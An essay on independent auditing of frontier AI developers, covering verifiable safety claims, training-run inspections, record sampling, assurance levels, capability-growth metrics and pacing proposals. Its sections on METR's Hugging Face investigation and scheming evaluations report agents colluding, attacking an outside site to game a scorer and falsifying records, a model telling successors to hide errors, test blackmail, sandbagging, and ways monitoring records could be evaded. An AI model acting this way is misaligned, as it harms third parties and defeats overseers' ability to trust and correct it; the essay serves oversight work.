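An evaluator with no financial tie to a company can still misjudge it by testing the wrong thing or trusting incomplete records. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes how outside auditors could avoid such mistakes. They would verify a company's safety and security claims, and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would need secure access to information the company does not publish. Several of the paper's authors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which could gain business if such audits became normal.

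The audits would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse of AI, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. Concentration of power is not listed, though an executive's misuse of a model could fall under the first category. Auditors would examine the whole company, including its unreleased models, its computing hardware and how its managers make decisions. Otherwise they might test the public version of a model and overlook a version with different safeguards that the company built for a government agency.

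### Choosing claims that evidence can refute

An auditor learns very little when a company calls its model safe, because the company can reconcile almost any test result with that claim. She needs a narrower claim that specifies the model, the period and what would count as a violation. She then works out what she would expect to find if the claim were false, and looks for evidence that would be different if it were true.

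Apollo Research, which specialises in testing AI for deception, is examining four such claims at OpenAI. They concern subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the rules and safeguards that keep it under its developers' control. Mowshowitz quotes the claims from OpenAI's announcement. The table restates them and adds what could refute each one.

| Claim | What would refute it | What an evaluator would need to see |
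|---|---|---|
| Training did not give the model an incentive for subversion | Training tasks that rewarded the model for deceiving or evading its overseers | Training data, rewards, the model's attempts at the tasks, checkpoints |
| Strong evaluations and red-teaming do not bring out subversion | A repeatable test in which the model undermines a safeguard | The model itself, with freedom to design new tests |
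| Models have not attempted subversion during internal use | One confirmed attempt | Records of internal use and alerts from the monitoring systems |
| Reasoning behind subversion would be detectable | A known case of subversion that the monitors missed | The model's written reasoning, the monitors, and examples of real or staged subversion |

One confirmed attempt would refute the claim about internal use, but the claim is hard to prove because a search that finds nothing may have missed something. The claim about evaluations depends on what counts as "strong", since testers who find no subversion may not have tried hard enough.

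To test whether reasoning would be detectable, Apollo needs cases in which a model is known to have misbehaved, perhaps because researchers trained it to do so. Apollo can then check whether OpenAI's monitors notice. Reading ordinary transcripts is not enough. The result also affects the claim about internal use, because an absence of suspicious reasoning in the records means little if models can hide their reasoning.

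Auditors could test claims about who commands the AI in the same way. A company might state that only 20 named employees can change the instructions its strongest model follows. One change by anyone else would refute this claim, and an auditor with a complete record of changes could check for one. Apollo's four claims include nothing similar.

Apollo plans to publish two reports, one on training and one on the other three claims. Each will list the questions Apollo could not assess. Apollo can use what employees say as a lead, but it can publish that information only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it from other evidence.

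### Looking at training and internal use

Until recently, companies called in outside evaluators only after training, shortly before a model's public release, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*. By then, a company has usually trained the model in several stages and corrected faults along the way, and its staff may have used earlier versions for months.

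Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) explains why the end of training is too late to look for scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. A scheming model can pass a test at that stage if it never visibly misbehaves while people have effective oversight and its reasoning is too obscure for them to work out what it would do in other situations. Earlier in training, one of these conditions may not hold yet. For example, a half-trained model might write openly about deceiving the system that grades it, then later stop writing this down but keep the goal.

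Apollo is very uncertain about how often this happens, and nobody has yet found a fully developed schemer in ordinary use. But there are signs that training can produce relevant behaviour. UA.News reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, began during training to leave instructions telling later versions of itself to hide errors and misbehaviour from users. An evaluator who saw only the finished model would have depended on OpenAI to disclose this.

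Apollo proposes three types of examination. In **checkpoint tests**, evaluators test copies of the model that the company saved during training. The company can run the evaluators' tests itself and return the results, but direct access is more useful because evaluators can follow up an odd answer with new questions.

**Data inspections** cover the examples, tasks and rewards the company used in training, and the model's attempts at those tasks. Suppose a checkpoint pretends to share its developers' aims during an evaluator's test. This is much more worrying if the model was rewarded for doing the same during training, which only the training records would show. Inspectors could also see whether the behavior came from one faulty set of examples, which is fairly easy to replace, or from a slight pressure across hundreds of tasks.

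Training data can also show whether a company trained its model to do well on a test. According to TecnoAndroid, John Steidley of Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI capabilities, says evaluators need the data for this reason when they test whether a model resists being shut down.

In a **process review**, the company hands over a log of problems it noticed during training and what it did about them. For example, staff who find alarming reasoning in a model might add training examples with more acceptable reasoning. Doing this once may be sensible, but doing it many times may in effect train the model to produce acceptable-looking reasoning whatever its goals. Apollo admits that nobody yet knows how much of this correction is too much.

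Training methods are among a company's most valuable secrets. Evaluators can analyse large datasets on the company's own machines without copying them, but they cannot unlearn an idea that fits into one sentence, so companies would rely on confidentiality agreements to protect such ideas. Apollo suggests starting with a small section of training between two checkpoints that behave very differently, or with an old training run. The work could run alongside training and need not delay a release. Apollo intends to offer such assessments, so it has an interest in persuading companies to want them.

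If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to count the refusal against the company's claim, as auditors in other industries do. An independent body would settle disagreements about whether the reason was good enough.

### Sampling the records

To test the claim about internal use, an evaluator might have to search more records than anyone could read. Suppose a company has 100 million records of its models' actions, and one in 10,000 shows a violation. A random record then has a 0.9999 chance of being clean, and the chance that *n* random records are all clean is 0.9999^*n*. This falls to 5 per cent when *n* is 29,956, so an evaluator who checks about 30,000 random records has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one violation.

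An evaluator who finds no violations can use the same arithmetic to estimate how common they might be. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of finding none in *n* records is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a small *p* this is close to e^(−*np*), which equals 5 per cent when *np* is about 3. The evaluator can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the rate is no higher than about 3/*n*. If 300 records contain no violations, the upper limit is about 1 per cent, and if 30,000 contain none, it is about one in 10,000. At that second limit, an archive of 100 million records could still contain 10,000 violations.

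This calculation assumes the reviewer recognises every violation she sees. If she recognises only half of them, the limit doubles to about 6/*n*. It also assumes the records are independent. If 30,000 records come from only 100 agents, and an agent that misbehaves does so throughout its work, the evaluator has in effect looked at 100 cases, and as many as 3 per cent of agents could be misbehaving.

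Missing records can do much more damage. Suppose 1 per cent of the records never reached the archive. Even if a sample of 30,000 archived records is clean, all the missing ones could contain violations. The upper limit for the whole set would be about 1.01 per cent, a hundred times higher than the limit from the sample alone. If the records disappeared at random, the sample would still be representative. But an agent that misbehaves may crash the system that records its actions, in which case the missing records are the most likely to contain violations.

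Sampling fails if someone has removed all the incriminating records, because even an evaluator who read the entire archive would find nothing. She would need other evidence that the archive is complete. One way to get it is compute accounting, in which auditors compare the computing power a company used with the activities it has declared. A large amount of unexplained use could point to a hidden project. Brundage and colleagues say this is technically difficult, and expect auditors doing less thorough work to take the company's figures on trust.

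Random sampling is also a poor way to look for a rare but serious abuse of power. If an executive's order to train a secretly loyal model left a single record among 100 million, a sample of 30,000 would have a 0.03 per cent chance of including it. Checking every item on a much shorter list would be better, such as all large training runs or all changes to the instructions of the company's strongest models.

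### Four levels of assurance

An auditor who finds no problems in a sample of records should tell readers whether she also checked that the records were complete. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels to make such differences clear. At higher levels, auditors take fewer of the company's statements on trust. The table shows the access auditors need at each level and the kind of conclusion they can draw.

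| Level | Duration and rough cost | Access | Conclusion it could support | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Questions to several versions of a model, with safeguards on or off; some internal documents; key staff | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the model can reliably help with new kinds of cyber attack | Abilities that are hard to bring out; undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment |
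| 2: moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some view of the inside of models; samples of logs and training data; records of computing power and decisions; staff from several departments | The auditors repeated the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| 3: high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models, training data and relevant staff; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | The company carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring systems |
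| 4: very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, checks on hardware, unannounced inspections, several separate audit teams | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion |

At level 2, auditors assume that their samples are representative and that nobody at the company is actively deceiving them. That is reasonable if they are looking for carelessness, but it is a serious weakness if they are looking for an executive who reserves a model for a few associates, since he would probably hide it. An auditor would need level 3 to have a good chance of detecting such concealment. Level 3 also requires someone other than the company to pay for the audit, which rules out arrangements like Anthropic's current one with Accenture.

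In January 2026 the paper described level 1 as achievable and level 2 as possible by the middle of the year with some investment. It recommended level 1 for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Level 3 seemed very difficult, and level 4 was not yet feasible. Auditors still lack reliable ways to account for computing power and to prove that nobody has changed a record. Cost is not the main obstacle, because several million dollars a year is less than large American companies pay for a financial audit.

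Apollo's four-month pilot seems to fall between levels 1 and 2. Apollo can examine training data and checkpoints, which goes beyond level 1, but it is studying only subversion, in agreed models and periods, and can interview only staff selected by OpenAI. A level 2 audit would look more broadly at how the company makes decisions. Some of this may come later. Transluce plans to study in 2027 how OpenAI uses test results to decide whether a model is ready for release, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026).

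An audit finding can also go out of date within days if the company changes the model or its safeguards. Brundage and colleagues therefore want every audit report to state the conditions under which its findings hold. If a condition changed, any finding that depended on it would automatically lapse until somebody reviewed it.

### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research examined how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face in July 2026. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them about $400,000 worth of free model use for their analysis.

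The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. Six were about the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, their collaboration and any attempt at concealment. OpenAI asked for the other, which was whether the design of the cyber evaluation had contributed to the attack. It also chose the period, from 26 June to 13 July.

On their first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and reasoning. OpenAI had found them by searching for signs of the intrusion. This was a reasonable way to reconstruct the attack, but the investigators could not tell from these transcripts what share of agents had taken part, because agents that stayed out of it were less likely to appear in the search. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used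 the agents' main message board for coordination. In total, the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. They also spoke in some depth to nine OpenAI researchers.

To check how complete the transcripts were, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. They concluded that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board. Even if they had traced all 100 messages, about 3 per cent of messages could still have come from other agents, by the rule of 3/*n*. Many transcripts also had small gaps, so they estimated that they had seen a little over 90 per cent of the activity.

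They found that the 700 or so attackers belonged to a group of about 1,200 agents that had communicated although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and the group looked for ways to make the automatic scoring system pass them anyway. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that system worked. They recognised that this was wrong and outside their task, but joined in because they wanted to help the other agents.

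The question about instructions helps distinguish loss of control from misuse by a person. All or nearly all of the agents had started with ordinary evaluation tasks and instructions to solve each one by a specified method. This makes it unlikely that an employee ordered the attack, although the investigators were not specifically looking for such an order.

About 95 per cent of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so pre-release tests would not have covered it. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo Research tested Sol before its release and found no evidence that it posed a "substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming" than the comparison models. Apollo's *Scheming research* lists the result under 9 July, two days before the attack began. The attack does not contradict this limited finding, but anyone who took the finding as reassurance about how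 OpenAI's agents would behave together was mistaken.

The investigators also found that agents had falsified entries in at least 96 of the transcripts used as evidence, about 7 per cent. All of the falsifications were small, obvious experiments, and the investigators found no sign that an agent had falsified entries to hide something important. They could not rule this out, because a successful falsification might leave no trace.

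The AI agents that helped the investigators read the transcripts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. The model made mistakes that they did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was assessing. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. The investigators did not catch it lying, but were not confident they would have. Checking some of its work with another company's model would have reduced this risk, though OpenAI might have objected to sharing the transcripts.

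The investigators did not examine whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned remedies were adequate. They could not question the research model because OpenAI had deactivated it. They also could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask the company for data.

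According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had earlier said that a full investigation would need to trace the behaviour to particular training runs if possible and judge whether the company's remedies would work. This could take weeks or months, but Wijk and colleagues had six days. They praised OpenAI for sharing so much and stand by their conclusions, but acknowledged that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of their decisions about the text.

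Some readers blamed OpenAI for the limits. In the online discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, one commenter called for investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates air crashes. The commenter wants legislators to consider requiring this after serious incidents if companies will not agree to it. Investigators with such powers could have chosen which period to study and which records to collect.

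Evaluators also have to check again after a company says it has fixed a problem. METR and Redwood found flaws in OpenAI's monitoring system that summer, but CNA reports that they did not verify the fixes.

### Weak tests and models that recognise them

Evaluators cannot be sure from a model's past behaviour how it will act in a new situation. They run tests to find out, but Redwood's Alex Mallen says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that it is "very difficult" to know whether the results apply outside the test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, adds that this is harder with groups of agents than with single models, because more things can vary.

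In July 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute criticised many of the tests used to detect scheming by AI models. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, the institute objected that researchers relied on anecdotes, lacked clear hypotheses and control conditions, and overstated their results. The institute compared these researchers with scientists in the 1970s who were too eager to believe that chimpanzees had learned sign language. A control condition might show, for example, that a model which seemed to be scheming was only following its instructions.

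Anthropic's best-known test illustrates the dispute. Its researchers gave models access to the emails of a fictional man who planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. Some models threatened to expose the affair. Aengus Lynch, who led the study, explained that his team had closed off the harmless alternatives one by one. If a model tried to email the chief executive, for instance, they wrote into the scenario that he was on a plane. The model could still have accepted its replacement.

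The test showed that a model could resort to blackmail in a contrived situation, but not how often one would do so in ordinary use. Its defenders say it was meant to show what a model could do, since searching for the worst possible behaviour can reveal dangers early. Greenblatt also objected to critics who misread the institute's report as a verdict on the whole field. The institute had praised the control condition in a study he led, and wanted researchers to use better methods, not to give up.

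Apollo pointed out in 2024 that a company may go to court if a test result prevents it from releasing a model. A judge would probably give little weight to a test without a clear hypothesis or a control.

Models that recognise tests create a different problem. According to O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness*, a model might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging, or behave better than usual when evaluators are testing its intentions. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports test awareness rates of 1 to 2 per cent for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 20.6 per cent for experimental models trained with reinforcement learning. When researchers suppressed this awareness, covert misbehaviour increased.

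Models' awareness that they are being tested can make a safety measure look more effective than it is. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo reported that a training method had reduced covert actions about thirtyfold, but this awareness may have contributed to the improvement. OpenAI later acknowledged in a post on its alignment research site that such awareness had already affected the results of some evaluations.

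Other experiments suggest the effect may be smaller. *Scheming evals mislead in both directions* reports that models behaved about the same whether they believed they were in a test or in real use, and notes that Google DeepMind and the research group LASR found the same. But the automatic methods for detecting scheming were unreliable, and people found the errors only by reading the transcripts. An auditor who reports a single rate of misbehaviour should therefore say how she measured it and how many cases a person checked.

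Evaluators still see value in testing. Conrad Stosz of Transluce told NPR that test results remain among the best evidence about the safety of AI systems. Mallen thinks there is fairly strong evidence that current models do not cheat on tasks in pursuit of very long-term goals. Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluators need to examine models' internals as well as their behaviour. O'Brien also wants developers to keep models' reasoning readable. Records of internal use can help too, because they show what a model did outside tests.

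Better methods will not help much if evaluators have too little time to use them. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed to examine OpenAI's Astra in five business days and received four, so it reduced the scope of its work. A voluntary standard for evaluators says at least 20 business days are often necessary. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that evaluators accept such terms because the companies have all the bargaining power. He wants the law to require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

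## Checking how fast AI capability is growing

An accurate audit can be out of date within a few months because the company keeps training more capable models, so overseers need to know how fast capability is growing. Growth could speed up sharply through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems.

### Faster research and self-sustaining loops

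Companies already use their models to help develop the next ones. Claude writes more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic adds to its systems, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). In full recursive self-improvement, a model would build its successor with no human involvement. Amodei calls this "dangerous and ill-advised" for any company.

AI can speed up research without creating a self-sustaining loop. Suppose a company's researchers need 12 months to develop each generation of models. If AI doubles their speed once, each generation takes six months, and three generations take 18 months instead of 36. But if each new generation also doubles the speed of research on the next, the three generations take six months, three months and six weeks, or ten and a half months in all, and later ones arrive faster still. The loop would be self-sustaining if this continued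 without human effort.

Improvements may also become harder to find. If each generation takes twice as much research as the last, the doubling in speed only cancels this out, and every generation takes six months. A shortage of computing power for experiments could slow the loop further.

A company can pull far ahead even without a self-sustaining loop. If one of two equally advanced companies doubles its rate of progress while the other keeps its pace, after 12 months it will be ahead by a year's progress at the old rate. Amodei says leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so this would be an unusually large lead.

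Outsiders could easily miss an acceleration in AI capability because they mostly compare released models. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. Mowshowitz observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could have seen steady progress apart from a single jump at Claude Mythos. The acceleration became clear only with the internal models included. Such a gap between internal and public models could also give a few insiders exclusive access to the most capable AI before anyone outside knew how capable it was.

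### Evidence of acceleration in 2026

The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that Anthropic had made roughly two years of progress in one. The estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

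METR's overall range is wider, from 1.3 to 3, and applies to well-defined tasks. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) says the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check. It adds that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make normal progress look like acceleration. The figure also depends on which models are included. Anthropic had reported 1.7 when it released Haiku 5.5, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models.

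METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. If that figure is right, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9.

Anthropic's staff gave a much higher number in informal Slack polls, where users of the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR regards the polls as very weak evidence, and the figure might not apply to the company as a whole. Suppose AI does half of the work 12 times as fast but cannot speed up the other half, which might include waiting for experiments to finish. The work then takes 0.5 + 0.5/12, or about 0.54, of the original time, so the company is only about 1.85 times as fast.

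In its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised the company's use of a staff survey. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that progress could accelerate greatly before AI could fully automate research. METR's November findings support this second objection, since progress had nearly doubled even though Anthropic's researchers still used AI mainly as an assistant.

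There is less evidence of a self-sustaining loop. METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more, and it saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months. But its view of the obstacles changed several times during the investigation, and it has little confidence in this conclusion. On 30 November, Amodei wrote that AI could not yet build its successors without people, though it might be able to soon.

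OpenAI attributes the steep improvement in its base models in 2026 mostly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and in smaller part to automation. It also says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models. This account is compatible with METR's, because METR measured performance on tests at one company and OpenAI described one stage of training at another. Together they support the claim that AI is speeding up research, but not that the process could continue without people.

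Outsiders cannot check METR's reasoning in full, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish concedes that this makes METR's work harder to check, but says the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. This is a sensible reason not to publish them, but Anthropic could still show them to a second evaluator or a government supervisor under a duty of confidentiality.

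A second opinion would be useful because the result affects Anthropic's obligations. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks the company has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy. McCandlish promised a report on where Anthropic stands, but the company would be judging itself against a threshold it wrote.

### Other measures of growth

Anthropic also estimates the share of its research that AI leads. In September 2026 it reported that Claude had led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. "Leading" still meant working under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to rate the work.

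The share of work that AI leads depends heavily on what counts as a piece of work. A company where AI leads 26 of 100 research tasks could raise the share to 63 per cent by adding 100 small tasks and giving them all to AI, even if AI had learned to do nothing new. An overseer would need to see the list of tasks, have people rate a sample of them again, and check whether AI led the important ones.

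METR's time horizon is easier to compare between companies. METR finds out how long tasks take skilled people, gives the tasks to a model, and estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. In December 2025, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes for that model. At an 80 per cent success rate, the horizon was only 27 minutes. Quoting the first figure without its success rate could give the impression that the model can be left to work unsupervised for an afternoon.

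The estimate is least reliable for the strongest models because there are too few long tasks to test them on. Even for Opus 4.5, the upper limit was over 20 hours, which METR thought was probably noise. In May 2026, METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with the tasks it had.

The amount of computing power is harder to misinterpret, but it is only loosely related to capability. An overseer can estimate the size of a training run by multiplying the number of chips by the operations each can perform per second, the share of that capacity in use, and the running time. Leaked data suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. An A100 can perform about 3.1 × 10^14 operations a second. If OpenAI used a third of that capacity for 95 days, the total was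 about 2 × 10^25 operations.

Transformer cites an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that GPT-5 used less computing power for pretraining than its predecessor. Researchers had found ways to improve a model with less computing power. An overseer who watched only for larger training runs would have missed this, as well as the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic.

### What perplexity measures

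OpenAI wants companies to track perplexity, which is closer to capability. Perplexity measures how uncertain a base model is when it predicts text it has not seen before. A company makes a base model by pretraining a language model to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a huge collection of text. It then trains the base model further to answer questions or carry out tasks. HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開* (2026) gives the example of a model that narrows the next token down to ten equally likely candidates, which has a perplexity of 10. A model that predicted every token with certainty would have a perplexity of 1.

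To calculate a language model's perplexity, a tester records the probability *p* that the model gave to each actual next token. The average of −ln *p* is the log-perplexity, and *e* raised to that average is the perplexity.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, disclosed the log-perplexity of the company's models since GPT-3.5. It was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for the model that began solving open problems in mathematics. Assuming natural logarithms, which are usual, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1, and the typical (geometric mean) probability that the models assigned to the correct token rose from 37 to 47 per cent. These changes seem small compared with the difference in what the models could do.

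Pachocki argues that perplexity remains useful as models outgrow benchmarks, and that it tracks progress whether people or AI did the research. But perplexity covers only pretraining. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's figures barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. An overseer relying on perplexity would have seen almost no progress in that time, even though the company made its models much more capable by training them to reason step by step.

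Log-perplexity is also hard to compare between companies, partly because it depends on how each company's software divides text into tokens. Suppose a model's values of −ln *p* for a passage add up to 900. The log-perplexity is 0.9 if the software divides the passage into 1,000 tokens, but 1.0 if it uses 900 longer ones, even though the model predicts the passage equally well. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this difference, but the results would still depend on the test text. OpenAI measured its figures on its own internal code, so an outside evaluator cannot test other models on the same text without the company's help.

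According to HeadTopics, Microsoft tested one of its base models on the same data OpenAI used and got 0.819, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. But PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief warned that companies' scores are not directly comparable. An evaluator could make better comparisons by running every company's base models on the same secret collection of text. The text would have to stay secret because a model trained on it would score well without being more capable.

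Some of what people write is unpredictable, so a model's log-perplexity cannot fall to zero, and nobody knows how low it could go. If the limit were 0.60, a fall from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of the avoidable uncertainty. If it were 0.20, the same fall would remove only a seventh. Small improvements could therefore matter more as models approach the limit, and an overseer would not know how close they were.

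### How often to inspect

If capability doubles every *D* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*T*/*D*) between inspections *T* months apart. With a doubling time of four months, it doubles three times between annual audits, growing by a factor of eight. METR estimated in January 2026 that the time horizon of models since 2024 had doubled faster, every 89 days. The table shows how much capability would grow between inspections at each rate.

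| Time between inspections | Growth if capability doubles every four months | Growth if capability doubles every 89 days |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 8 times | About 17 times |
| Six months | About 2.8 times | About 4.1 times |
| Three months | About 1.7 times | About 2 times |
| One month | About 1.2 times | About 1.3 times |

Opus 4.5 has a time horizon of nearly five hours. Eightfold growth from there would produce a model that succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person about 39 hours, a full working week. At METR's rate, a doubling every 89 days, the horizon would reach about two working weeks in the same period.

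Time spent writing the report adds to the delay. If an auditor reports every six months and takes two months to write each one, readers will be using eight-month-old information by the time the next one appears. If capability doubles every four months, it will have quadrupled by then.

An overseer can also set the time between inspections by first deciding how much growth seems acceptable. To keep growth below 50 per cent between inspections, she would have to return every ten weeks if capability doubles every four months, or about every seven and a half weeks at METR's rate.

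Horizon length is only one measure of capability. A model that can complete tasks eight times as long is not necessarily eight times better at persuading people or finding security flaws. Capability also jumps when a company finishes training a model, so a fixed schedule works better if the company must also notify the overseer before each large training run and each time it starts using a new model internally.

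### Proposals to slow development

Amodei says slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers. He now thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. His September essay proposes three steps. Companies would coordinate on measures that include "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress", embedded evaluators would verify that companies kept to those limits, and governments would coordinate with each other, including with authoritarian states.

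In November, Amodei also proposed a waiting period during which a company could not use a new frontier model to improve future ones. He compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. He wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Safety research is exempt.

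In the earlier example of a loop, each generation took half as long as the last. If each generation depended on help from the one before, a 90-day wait would stop the interval between generations from shrinking below about three months, while a 14-day wait would do very little until generations were only weeks apart.

Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company moved staff to security work and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic will extend it if progress on safety and security is unsatisfactory.

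Pachocki proposes that companies agree not to pass a certain perplexity until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. One condition might be that they have a replacement for today's monitoring method, which is to read a model's written reasoning. He expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be. He has not proposed a first limit or a date.

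| Proposal | What an overseer would have to verify | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators with employee-like access | Evaluators know about every frontier model and can see what comparable staff see | A complete list of models; records of refused requests |
| Coordination among companies | Each company measures progress in the same way and stays within the limit | Test results for unreleased models; records of training runs |
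| Coordination among governments | No country is running a large project in secret | Chip supplies, data centres and their power use; inspections |
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | The new model does no work on more capable models during the wait | The date training ended; records of who used the model and for what |
| Delay to pretraining | The company has not started an equivalent run under another name | Computing schedules from before and after the decision |
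| Perplexity limit | No base model has passed the limit | Access to base models and secret test text |

The waiting period would be hard to police. A company could start using a nearly finished checkpoint before the wait began, or classify capability research as safety research, since a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may serve both purposes. An overseer would have to read a sample of the exempt work. From the same records, the overseer could see who had access to the new model during the wait and what they asked it to do. This makes the waiting period one of the few pacing proposals that could also reveal misuse by insiders, if the overseer looked for it.

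To verify that a company delayed a pretraining run for safety, an evaluator would need the original plan. Otherwise the company could claim that an ordinary hardware delay was for safety. The evaluator would also have to check how the company used the chips during the delay, since smaller experiments might make the postponed run more effective.

### Arguments against pacing

Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, who introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, think slowing down is not enough. Sanders says that drivers heading for a cliff should brake, not ease off the accelerator. Andrew Yoon of the AI safety nonprofit CivAI called the proposed waits "too fast" in comments to TechCrunch, according to Common Dreams. He thinks Amodei's plan would still let companies get dangerously close to full recursive self-improvement. The earlier example supports this criticism, because a 90-day wait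 would allow about four new generations a year.

Pachocki's admission that nobody knows which capabilities will appear next also strengthens the case for a ban. If a dangerous capability could emerge during training, testing the finished model might be too late. But a ban on AI that surpasses people would need some way to tell when a model was about to surpass them, and all the available measures have serious faults. A government that secretly ignored the ban could also end up with the only AI that surpasses people.

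Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country. Amodei promises to stop if he concludes that safe development is impossible, but Mowshowitz thinks Amodei hasn't explained how he would recognise this.

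Others expect AI to change society slowly enough for ordinary institutions to adapt. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that the largest economic and social effects will take decades, because it takes time to invent a method, build useful products with it and get people to adopt them. They prefer to make society more resilient, and warn that drastic measures against superintelligence could make matters much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

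METR's finding does not refute this, since test scores can rise quickly while most businesses change slowly. But slow adoption offers less protection against a company that uses its own models, because its leaders can benefit without first persuading millions of customers to reorganise their work.

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, fears that pacing would help incumbents. Freedom Bunker quotes him as complaining that large companies can afford "armies of lawyers" and would write the rules for everyone else. This resembles the charge that audits could support a cartel. He also objects that Amodei says a lot about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could block it. A waiting period that an agency can extend would give those officials another chance to play favourites, so each extension should come with written reasons and a right of appeal.

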